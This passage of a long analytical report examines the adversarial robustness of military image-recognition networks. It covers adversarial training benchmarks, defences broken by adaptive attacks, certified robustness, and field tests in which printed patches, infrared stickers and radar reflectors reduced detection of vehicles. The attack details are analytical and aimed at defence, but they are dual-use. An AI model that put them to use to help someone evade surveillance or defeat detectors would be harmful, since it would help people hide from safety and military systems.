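The network *f* has weights θ, and *y* is the correct label for image *x*. The inner part searches for the change δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. When ε is zero, this is ordinary training.

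No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a typical ten-step attack makes each round of training require about nine times as much computation. Their strongest network also needed 300 million synthetic training images, 6,000 times as many as in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

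Adversarial training needs less computation when it uses the one-step fast gradient sign attack, but it can fail abruptly. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) studied this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. In one run with a limit of 16/255, it began on the ninth pass through the training data. The network still resisted the one-step attack but lost its resistance to attacks with several steps, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would miss the problem. Lin traced the failure to shortcuts that defeat the training attack without making the network more robust, and developed training methods that prevent it.

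### Current benchmark results

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. In the table below, "clean accuracy" is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. "Attacked accuracy" is the share that the network labels correctly and that AutoAttack fails to alter in a way that causes an error. The CIFAR figures come from copies of the leaderboard made in April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, who checked them on a sample of 1,000 images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

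| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Top entry (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained | 79.7% | 62.3% |

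An undefended network misclassifies every attacked image, while a network with the best defence classifies nearly three-quarters correctly. Progress on the best defences has since stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

A failure rate of 26 per cent under attack is too high for even the most lenient safety level for occasional use, which allows about one failure in ten. This is a worst case, because it assumes the attacker can edit every pixel of every image. But 8/255 is a small change, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, and accuracy falls quickly with larger changes. In Lin's tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy under attack of one method of adversarial training was 46.95 per cent at 8/255, 33.30 per cent at 12/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255, close to the 10 per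 cent expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Protection against one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten networks lost an average of 23.5 points when tested against the worst of several types of change instead of a single type. The ten were not the leaderboard's top ten, so the figure may not hold for the best defences.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their network, and estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score is also an unfair target. The study was small, but it suggests that the best network, which falls about 26 points short of a perfect score, trails people by about 16.

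Closing the remaining gap by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to match people on CIFAR-10, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. The 2025 paper *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that better data and training objectives mattered more than scale. In its results, ten times more training data reduced the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4 per cent.

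Making a network robust also reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, and the size of the loss depends on the comparison. On RobustBench, the best defended CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on such images than the undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) argues that this understates the loss, because the best undefended networks elsewhere reach 99.5 per cent. It compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR figures are approximate because many designs had no exact undefended counterpart, whereas every ImageNet network had one.

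The loss of accuracy on clean images matters most to an armed force when attacks are rare. Suppose a defended network gets 20 per cent of clean images and 40 per cent of attacked images wrong, while an undefended network gets 12 per cent and 100 per cent wrong. The defended network makes fewer errors overall only if the enemy attacks more than about 12 per cent of the images. However, an enemy who knew that the network was undefended would have more reason to attack.

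### Why many defences failed

Adversarial training has held up, but many other defences failed the first time someone made a determined attempt to break them. The most common reason is that they hid the slopes the attacker uses without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated slope is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. The network itself is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the defence can calculate the slopes as if the rounding were absent, or use a transfer attack.

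An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to publish or field a fixed system first, which attackers can then study for as long as they like. The same problem affects software meant to detect altered images and raise a warning, the safeguard Allioux recommends for unfamiliar inputs. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a change that fools both it and the network.

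RobustBench records several collapses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

- Four published defences with clean accuracies between 89 and 94 per cent kept only 0 to 1.35 per cent under AutoAttack. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences.
- A defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, scored 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack and 7.4 per cent under a different combination of attacks.
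- A defence based on differential equations scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20 per cent when testers transferred attacks from the ordinary adversarially trained network on which its designers had built it.

In the last case, the attack without access to the network's internals worked better than the attack with full access, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

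AutoAttack, the standard test, can also overstate robustness. MeanSparse, an addition to the top CIFAR-10 network, raised the network's AutoAttack score to 75.28 per cent, but an attack that worked around the addition reduced this to 73.10, slightly below the network's score without it. RobustBench therefore ranks MeanSparse second, while Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack scores, lists it as the most robust. The second-placed CIFAR-100 network, which also uses MeanSparse, dropped from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent.

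The critics are right that many claimed defences were worthless, but not all of them were. Networks that rely on adversarial training alone have held up much better. When researchers ran a further attack on leaderboard entries of this kind, the scores fell by less than 0.2 of a point.

Weak testing persists partly because good testing takes a lot of time and computing power. RobustBench's maintainers say that adaptive attacks are very time-consuming and cannot be standardised, since each must be tailored to the defence it targets. They restrict the leaderboard to defences that suit automatic testing, and exclude most that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image. They say such defences often only make slope-based attacks harder. Even the automatic test can require too much computing power. For that reason, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images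 and 40 attack steps instead of 100.

### Proofs of robustness

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter a model's answer on a given input. The two main methods are randomised smoothing and bound propagation.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network label every copy and reports the most common label. An attacker who shifts the original image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled "tank" can change only a little. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 exactly how little. In the simplest form of their result, the label cannot change as long as the L2 size of the attack stays below the certified radius *R*:

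*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This form of the result gives no guarantee if *p* is one half or less.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the label "tank". By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 0.997. The inverse normal of 0.997 is about 2.75, so *R* is about 0.69. The attack on the linear model had an L2 size of 1.0, so it would lie outside this radius. Doubling the noise would double the radius to about 1.4 if every copy still received the label "tank", but stronger noise hides more detail, so fewer copies usually do. The method is also slow, because a camera that takes ten images a second would require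 10,000 network runs a second.

Bound propagation replaces each input number with a range and calculates the range of possible outputs. If an input has midpoint *c* and can vary by *r* on either side, then a unit with weights *w* and constant term *b* has

midpoint = *b* + Σ *w* × *c*  and  half-width = Σ |*w*| × *r*

The program applies the fixed function to both ends of the range and moves to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can succeed. In the linear example, the half-width of the range is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0, which is exactly the effect of the worst attack.

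The ranges become too wide in deeper networks because the method calculates each unit's range separately, even though different units depend on the same inputs. Suppose two units both output the value *x*, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the calculated range runs from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the ranges can be too wide to prove anything, even about a robust network.

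Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this limits what it can learn. RobustBench lists one such network from 2020. Its proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 32.24 per cent, just below its attacked accuracy of 32.64 per cent, so the proof was nearly as tight as it could be. But its clean accuracy was only 44.73 per cent, less than half that of the best undefended networks. The leaderboard is not intended to collect certified methods, so this result does not show how well later ones can perform.

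Exact verification avoids the loose ranges by working through the network's possible internal states, and ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that the difficulty can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, which limited exact methods at the time to small networks.

A certificate guarantees only that the label for one image will stay the same if the pixels change within a set limit, and that label may be wrong. A proof for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover the changes a camouflage net makes to an image of a tank.

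### Whether robust networks see categories as people do

Adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision in some respects. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers created images that made a robust network and an ordinary one disagree. People tended to agree with the robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their robust network sometimes fooled people too. If robust networks used the same categories as people, operators could predict their mistakes more easily.

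To test this, Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks and generated 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. One network might label an image "military plane" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. Each network agreed with individual people in 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of cases, about what chance would give. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice in 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of cases.

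The coin-toss figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. On every image, one of the two networks matched each person's choice and the other did not, so the average over all four networks had to be 50 per cent, and they could not all agree with people. One network could still have done much better than the others, but none did.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in creating the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The 14-point gap shows that these networks categorise images differently from people, at least when the images are unusual. Among the 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people more often. Hoak, Li and McDaniel found a similarly weak overall relationship between robustness and similarity to human vision across 144 models.

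These results make it harder for a crew to judge when to trust a robust network, because the software may still misread an image that looks clear to a person. But mistakes that a person would not make are easier to catch.

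## Attacks and failures outside the laboratory

An enemy on the ground can try to fool a network by painting a vehicle, covering it or parking a dummy beside it. Researchers have hidden real cars from neural networks in this way, but mostly at short range and with full knowledge of the network. Two well-known failures of US military recognition software did not require such knowledge.

Accounts of these failures often fail to distinguish three causes. An optimised adversarial pattern is a design found by computer search to make a particular network fail, and it may look like coloured noise to a person. Camouflage and decoys make a target look like something else, or something else look like a target, and armies used them against human observers long before image-recognition software existed. A wooden tank that fools a network may also fool a pilot, so it is evidence against networks only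 if another observer or method would have done better. Distribution shift, in which the inputs in use differ from the training data, can cause failures without any enemy action.

### Printed patterns on real vehicles

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed optimised patterns and placed them on or around three real cars to attack YOLOv3, a common network for finding objects in images, which they had trained on overhead photographs of cars. They knew all of the network's weights, and they designed the patterns using photographs of the two places where they later ran the tests. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

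The network gives each object a confidence score from 0 to 1 that something is there. In the street, posters of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the cars' roofs cut the average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. In the car park, a roof poster cut the score to 21 per cent of normal for a blue car in the shade, 51 per cent for a grey car in the sun and 75 per cent for a white car in the sun. Only the blue car stood in the shade, so the results don't show whether colour or light made the difference. Patterned strips on the ground around a car, which the team tried only in the street, cut the score to 43 per cent of normal for one car and 75 per cent for another.

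These figures are confidence scores, not detection rates. The researchers normally counted a score of 0.5 or more as a detection. A car that usually scores 0.9 would fall below that threshold, on average, if a pattern cut its score to less than about 56 per cent of normal. Scores fell that far in nine of the 11 combinations of car, pattern and conditions. But these are averages, so the network may still have found the car in some frames, and a few such frames may be enough for software that tracks vehicles through a video.

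Woo and Lee (2026) reprint these field results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, so their paper is not a second field test. For their new experiments, they digitally pasted patterns onto photographs of the street. In those tests, the ground strips lowered the network's confidence more than the roof posters did, the reverse of the result with printed patterns. The ranking of attacks in digital tests is therefore a poor guide to which will work outdoors.

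*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy institute, describes a harder test, in which an enemy tries to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance. The team included Lohn, whose work on reliability standards had appeared two years earlier. They drove a Jeep around a remote site with desert, dense foliage and some buildings while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patterns to the Jeep that they had designed with full knowledge of the three networks under test.

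On a screen, these patterns had cut detection to nearly zero for all three networks. Outdoors, they worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet, about 30 metres, the networks detected the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the patterns had no effect because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues describe the outdoor results in words and pictures but give no detection rates, so nobody can compare them directly with the car park scores.

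The patterns in the earlier test worked at 40 and 60 metres, beyond the limit that the RAND team found. The two results are compatible because a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which varies with the camera as well as the height. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields to defeat aircraft watching from far away. That is true if the network can recognise a vehicle from a few pixels. If the network needs a closer view, the operator has to zoom in, which enlarges the pattern along with the vehicle. This supports the RAND team's advice to train networks to recognise targets at the smallest possible size, or to run several networks on differently scaled copies of the image.

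They also calculated that even a pattern that fooled the network in 99 per cent of frames would not hide a moving vehicle for long, because at 30 frames a second the network would still detect it about once every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as a footnote in the RAND report states. In practice, the same pattern seen from nearly the same angle will tend to fool the network many times in a row, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

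The study also gives high knowledge requirements as a reason why such attacks are impractical, but one of its experiments is evidence against this. The team trained a small network that classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attacker with its exact weights reduced this to 8 per cent. An attacker without the weights, training data or design reduced it to 18 per cent, or to 20 per cent when the attacker's own training images were blurred. Secrecy therefore preserved only 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images may be so uniform that an attacker can easily build a close copy of the target network, and pictures of military vehicles could well be more varied.

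### Thermal cameras

Many military sights detect heat, and attacks on thermal cameras have produced higher success rates than those on colour cameras. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) describes a test on two Mercedes cars, one black and one white, in outdoor and underground car parks. The researchers filmed the cars from various angles and distances, with a thermal camera one to two metres above the ground, and ran 3,688 images through a detection network. With the engines running, the network failed to detect the cars in 0.66 per cent of images without stickers and 91.49 per cent with optimised stickers. An hour after the engines had stopped, it still failed to detect the cars with optimised stickers in 88.42 per cent of images.

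A camera on a tripod in a car park has a view more like that of a ground robot or a sentry post than that of a drone. There is less evidence from aerial views. However, *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports that a patch much smaller than a vehicle hid the vehicle from a network designed for aerial images, while the network detected a vehicle without a patch in the same picture.

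Tests on people show that the success of attacks on infrared detectors depends heavily on distance and viewing angle. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) reports tests of special clothing at 72 combinations of the two. The clothing defeated the detector 91.86 per cent of the time on average and every time in 34 combinations, but only 49.26 per cent of the time in the worst one. In a similar test, *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) reports complete success from every angle at 3.8 metres, but 40.8 per cent in the worst case. A soldier can't choose the angle from which a drone approaches, so the worst case matters more than the average. Most weapons also search for targets from much farther away than a few metres.

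### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through vegetation, but untrained people find the pictures hard to read, which makes automated interpretation attractive. An attacker has to change the echoes, because paint does not alter a radar picture. The usual proposal is to use a corner reflector, a three-sided metal object that appears as a bright spot.

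Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors about a foot wide. They scored the network by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network detects, locates and labels objects. The network scored 57 on unaltered scenes and 32 when a reflector sat in the middle of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Retraining the network on scenes with reflectors raised its score to 56. The team did not test whether an enemy could defeat the retrained network by moving the reflectors, or by using enough of them to hide the vehicle altogether.

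*SAIPAS* (2025), which proposes a simulated attack, reports that no one had carried out any of these attacks with a real radar by late 2025. The term "physical attack" is misleading in this field, because researchers use it for simulations that model the physics of radar. Zhang and colleagues added that an enemy who can transmit false echoes can also deceive human analysts, and so has no reason to use a signal that fools only a network.

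Researchers compared an optimised attack on intercepted speech with cruder methods. A network that identified speakers from clips in Mandarin was right 82 per cent of the time. The optimised attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice, lowered this to 70 per cent, while plain static lowered it to 56 per cent and a slightly reduced sampling rate to 32. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that simple methods beat sophisticated ones, because the researchers took the optimised attack from a different task, turning speech into text, where it can succeed every time if the attacker can edit the recording directly. The attack also failed when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the recording process and the background noise together spoiled it. Newer attacks had survived playback in quiet rooms with success rates of 70 to 100 per cent, and the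 researchers thought that attacks on speech systems might be nearing practical use.

### How much the design of the pattern matters

Any large object on a car's roof hides part of the car, so researchers need to compare an attack with a random pattern of the same kind to find out how much of its effect comes from its design. Three of the studies did this. Du and colleagues made the comparison only on a screen. In the street, a random roof poster cut the network's confidence by 29 per cent and an optimised one cut it by 71 per cent. In the car park, the random poster cut it by 51 per cent and the optimised one by 88 per cent. The table gives the results of the other two studies.

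| Test | Measure | Nothing added | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof poster (digital) | Mean average precision | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Woo and Lee, ground strips (digital) | Mean average precision | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, engines running | Images in which the network missed the car | 0.7% | 6.2% | 91.5% |
| *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, engines off for an hour | Images in which the network missed the car | 1.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% |

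Random stickers had very little effect on the thermal camera, so almost the whole effect of the optimised stickers came from their design. In the overhead pictures, a random roof poster lowered the precision score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but their precision figures don't support this for the roof poster. Their confidence figures fit the claim better, since the random poster reduced the network's confidence by 29 per cent and the optimised one by 73 per cent.

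If a random poster produces most of the effect, an enemy needs no knowledge of the network. A tarpaulin or some branches might work nearly as well, which leaves the defender with the old problem of camouflage. The thermal result is a bigger problem for supporters of neural networks, because it shows a weakness that ordinary covering does not explain.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Marines evaded a military image-recognition system in a test for Squad X, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the test from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training the system to detect people while a squad of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the system's robot without being detected, and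 all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The story comes from Phil Root, then deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, who described the test to Scharre. DARPA ran the programme, so Root's account deserves some weight, but it is one official's recollection. The published account omits how often the system detected Marines who walked normally, how many attempts each Marine made and what kind of network the system used. Without a normal detection rate, readers cannot tell whether the tricks defeated a good detector or the detector was already poor. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023.

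The Marines used the box and the tree as camouflage, and their somersaults were a deliberate distribution shift, since the training data showed Marines walking. None of these methods used optimised patterns. A human guard might have missed a man behind a tree, but would probably have been suspicious of a box moving across open ground with giggling coming from inside. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, but had not learned more generally that boxes don't move by themselves.

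Another method would not necessarily have done better. A rule that raised an alarm at any movement would have detected the box, but it would also have gone off for every dog and loose tarpaulin. A detector based on a hand-written description of a walking person would have missed the somersaults for the same reason the network did.

### The Air Force targeting program

The other case is a clearer example of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it publicly in 2021. The best source is Defense One's report of his remarks, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from sensor data recorded at a slanting angle. The testers then used it to search for several missiles in data that another sensor had recorded from almost directly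 above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, and Simpson's remarks don't separate their effects, although people often attribute the failure to the new angle. He gave no sample size and did not name the program. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than the original report of a test with data from a second sensor. The case is good evidence that one experimental program failed badly when conditions changed, but it provides little evidence of how often such programs fail.

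Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its accuracy. A crew can work with a program that is often wrong if it also flags uncertain results, but this one would have given the crew most of its mistakes with high confidence. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic target recognition. More data would help, but Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians, according to Defense One. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

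The RAND team saw a milder version of the same problem before attaching any pattern to the Jeep. One of their networks, trained on satellite pictures of mostly urban areas, often labelled the Jeep as a building. In Woo and Lee's digital tests on pictures without a pattern, simulated weather such as rain, snow and fog lowered mean average precision from 56.2 to 34.2.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Smoke and dust on a battlefield should have effects similar to simulated fog, but public reports from Ukraine rarely break down hit rates by visibility. Unlike an adversarial pattern, smoke removes information from the image, so if it hides a vehicle completely, an operator watching the same video will not see the vehicle either. Partial cover is a better test of how people and networks differ, because a person may recognise a tank from its gun barrel when a network trained on whole tanks does not.

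The evidence on decoys is clearer. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers that had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the decoys, and their human crews were fooled into passing on the locations as genuine. A neural network might have made the same mistake, but the episode is no evidence that it would have done worse.

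In 2023 satellite pictures showed that Russia had covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres, plausibly to confuse image-recognition software. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said the following year that tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her remark does not show that the tyres ever saved a bomber. They may also work against older missiles, which compare the view ahead with a stored picture and use no neural network.

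Ukrainian drone companies deal with the risk of mistakes partly by keeping a person in charge. Every company that spoke to Military Times said that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike, and one of them, Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians. These are the companies' own accounts of their practice.

Speed has also mattered in the war because each side keeps changing its equipment in response to the other's. Zhang and colleagues drew the same lesson from the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War. They estimated that a software fix for a new attack would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install. Noticing the attack could take any length of time, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. If a network overlooks a hidden launcher, there is no wreckage to reveal the mistake, as there can be after a strike on a wooden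 decoy.

### Whether people and older weapons do any better

Defenders of neural networks can reply that deception has always worked in war, and that decoys fool pilots, gunners and heat-seeking missiles. They are right about most of the battlefield evidence, which does not show that replacing a network with another method would help. The wooden launchers deceived people, smoke blocks every camera's view, and crude static disrupted speaker recognition more than an elaborate attack did.

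The reply fails for the optimised patterns, because a person looking at the cars in the thermal or overhead tests could still have recognised them as cars. But a person may never see the images. In the RAND team's scenario, analysts can examine only a small part of the incoming video, so they check the targets that the software reports. This catches decoys, because a person checks every false alarm, but it doesn't catch vehicles that the software has missed. Similarly, an operator who approves every strike can prevent an attack on a bus, but approving strikes doesn't help the operator find a tank that the drone never reported.

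Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that older image-recognition methods, in which engineers choose the features by hand, are also vulnerable to small pixel changes. None of these field tests made a fair comparison by showing the same patterns to a neural network, an older method and a group of trained observers.

Using different kinds of sensor is a more promising defence, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar, but the software has to combine their data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It therefore failed to predict that she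 would cross the car's path, a fault as much of the ordinary code around the neural networks as of the networks themselves. According to the US accident investigators, a later version of the software that kept the record would have avoided the collision.

### RAND's two assessments

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They found such attacks hard to design and deploy, and thought an enemy would often have cheaper and more effective options. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

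*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study commissioned by the UK Foreign Office and published by RAND Europe on 29 September 2026, has a much more worried tone. It treats attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability, the condition in which rival states have little reason to start or escalate a war. Based on five scenarios, it warns that these attacks could favour the attacker over the defender, give non-state groups new options and raise the risk of miscalculation.

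The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different attacks. The 2022 study covered only attempts to hide something by changing the physical scene or a transmitted signal. It excluded decoys and attacks that break into a computer network and alter its data. The 2026 study includes attacks that disrupt or manipulate systems for military decisions and critical infrastructure. The finding that a pattern stops working above 30 metres is very little evidence about the threat from an intruder who can change the merged picture on a commander's screen.

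Zhang and colleagues mainly asked how likely an attack is to work, while the later study is about what could happen if an attack worked, or if people merely believed one could. Allies may lose confidence in a system they think is vulnerable, whether or not anyone can exploit it. In a crisis, commanders may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. If the Air Force's missile-recognition program had failed during a confrontation, staff might well have suspected sabotage even though the cause was a change of sensor. The consequences could be especially serious where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, since interference with one could look like an attack on the other.

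Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how often an attack would succeed. The field tests therefore remain the better evidence on whether a painted vehicle can escape detection, even though the RAND tests are more than four years old and used networks of that time. Other specialists share some of the later study's concern about attacks through computer networks. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against probably most adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an intruder who already has access. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*,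 takes a position between the two RAND studies, arguing that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

Replacing neural networks would not remove the danger from intruders, because anyone who can falsify the incoming data can mislead a fuzzy rule tree just as easily. A readable system could still help afterwards, because staff who can trace which inputs led to a wrong answer have a better chance of telling a malfunction from an attack before they respond.

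## Why two training runs give two different systems

Training the same network twice on the same data normally produces two different sets of weights. The two networks tend to score almost equally on ordinary test images but make some different mistakes, and they can differ more on unfamiliar images. Critics cite this as a reason to keep neural networks out of safety-critical work. How serious the problem is depends on which property has to stay the same, because engineers use "reproducible" for at least four.

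### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Two of the four are repeatable inference (same input, same output) and repeatable training (same data and code, same weights). A network with fixed weights comes close to repeatable inference because it does the same arithmetic each time, although rounding can change the last digits on a different processor. Chatbots that pick their words partly at random are a separate case. Even a network with perfectly repeatable inference can switch between "tank" and "lorry" as a vehicle drives past, because a camera never produces exactly the same picture twice.

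Equal behaviour across copies is a looser property than repeatable training, because separately trained networks may have different weights as long as they give the same answers. Finally, replicating a published result means that another team follows the description and gets a similar score. This can be hard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three implementations of one learning algorithm on the same simulated running robot, with networks of the same size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

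A safety case requires repeatable inference and frozen weights, because trial results apply only to the network tested. Training doesn't have to be repeatable, because an armed force can test one set of weights and copy it exactly to every aircraft.

Repeatable training is still useful for audits. Meyers (2025) argues in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that outsiders should be able to audit and reproduce safety-critical models. An inspector who reruns the training and gets identical weights can confirm that the declared data and code produced the fielded network, but not that the data are free of poisoned images.

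Whether separately trained copies behave alike matters whenever the developer retrains the network, for instance to add pictures of a new missile launcher. If they did, some of the evidence about the old network would also apply to the new one. Replication matters earlier, when a developer chooses a method because of its published scores.

### Where the variation comes from

Developers start from random weights because, if all the units in a layer begin with identical weights, training gives them identical updates and the layer works as though it had only one unit. In a University of Sheffield thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Security and Cyber Security Systems*, Rudd-Orthner (2022) tried identical starting weights on a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one pass through the training images, its accuracy was at best 28 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent from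 a random start.

The training program also shuffles the images and adjusts the weights after each small batch, so the order of the images affects how the weights change. Many developers add more randomness by flipping, shifting or partly masking the images. A computer calculates all these "random" choices from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same shuffles.

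Even with the same seed, two runs can differ because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine their partial results in whatever order they finish.

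Training can amplify even a difference in the sixteenth digit. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights led to as much disagreement between two finished networks as changing every random choice. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, although it depended on how long training lasted.

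This sensitivity may explain why some researchers found that starting weights caused more variation than data order, while others found the reverse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports similar effects from both in language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with only five runs in each condition, but they fit the idea that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation.

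Rounding can also affect mathematical proofs about a network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a 2025 verification competition in which the same check sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

### How often two copies disagree

Suppose two training runs each produce a network that is 95 per cent accurate, and the errors of one network are independent of the errors of the other. The probability that exactly one of them is right about an image is

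2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

Out of 10,000 images, both networks are right on the same 9,025 and wrong on the same 25. On the other 950, only one of them is right. Their accuracy is the same, so the usual test score does not reflect this difference.

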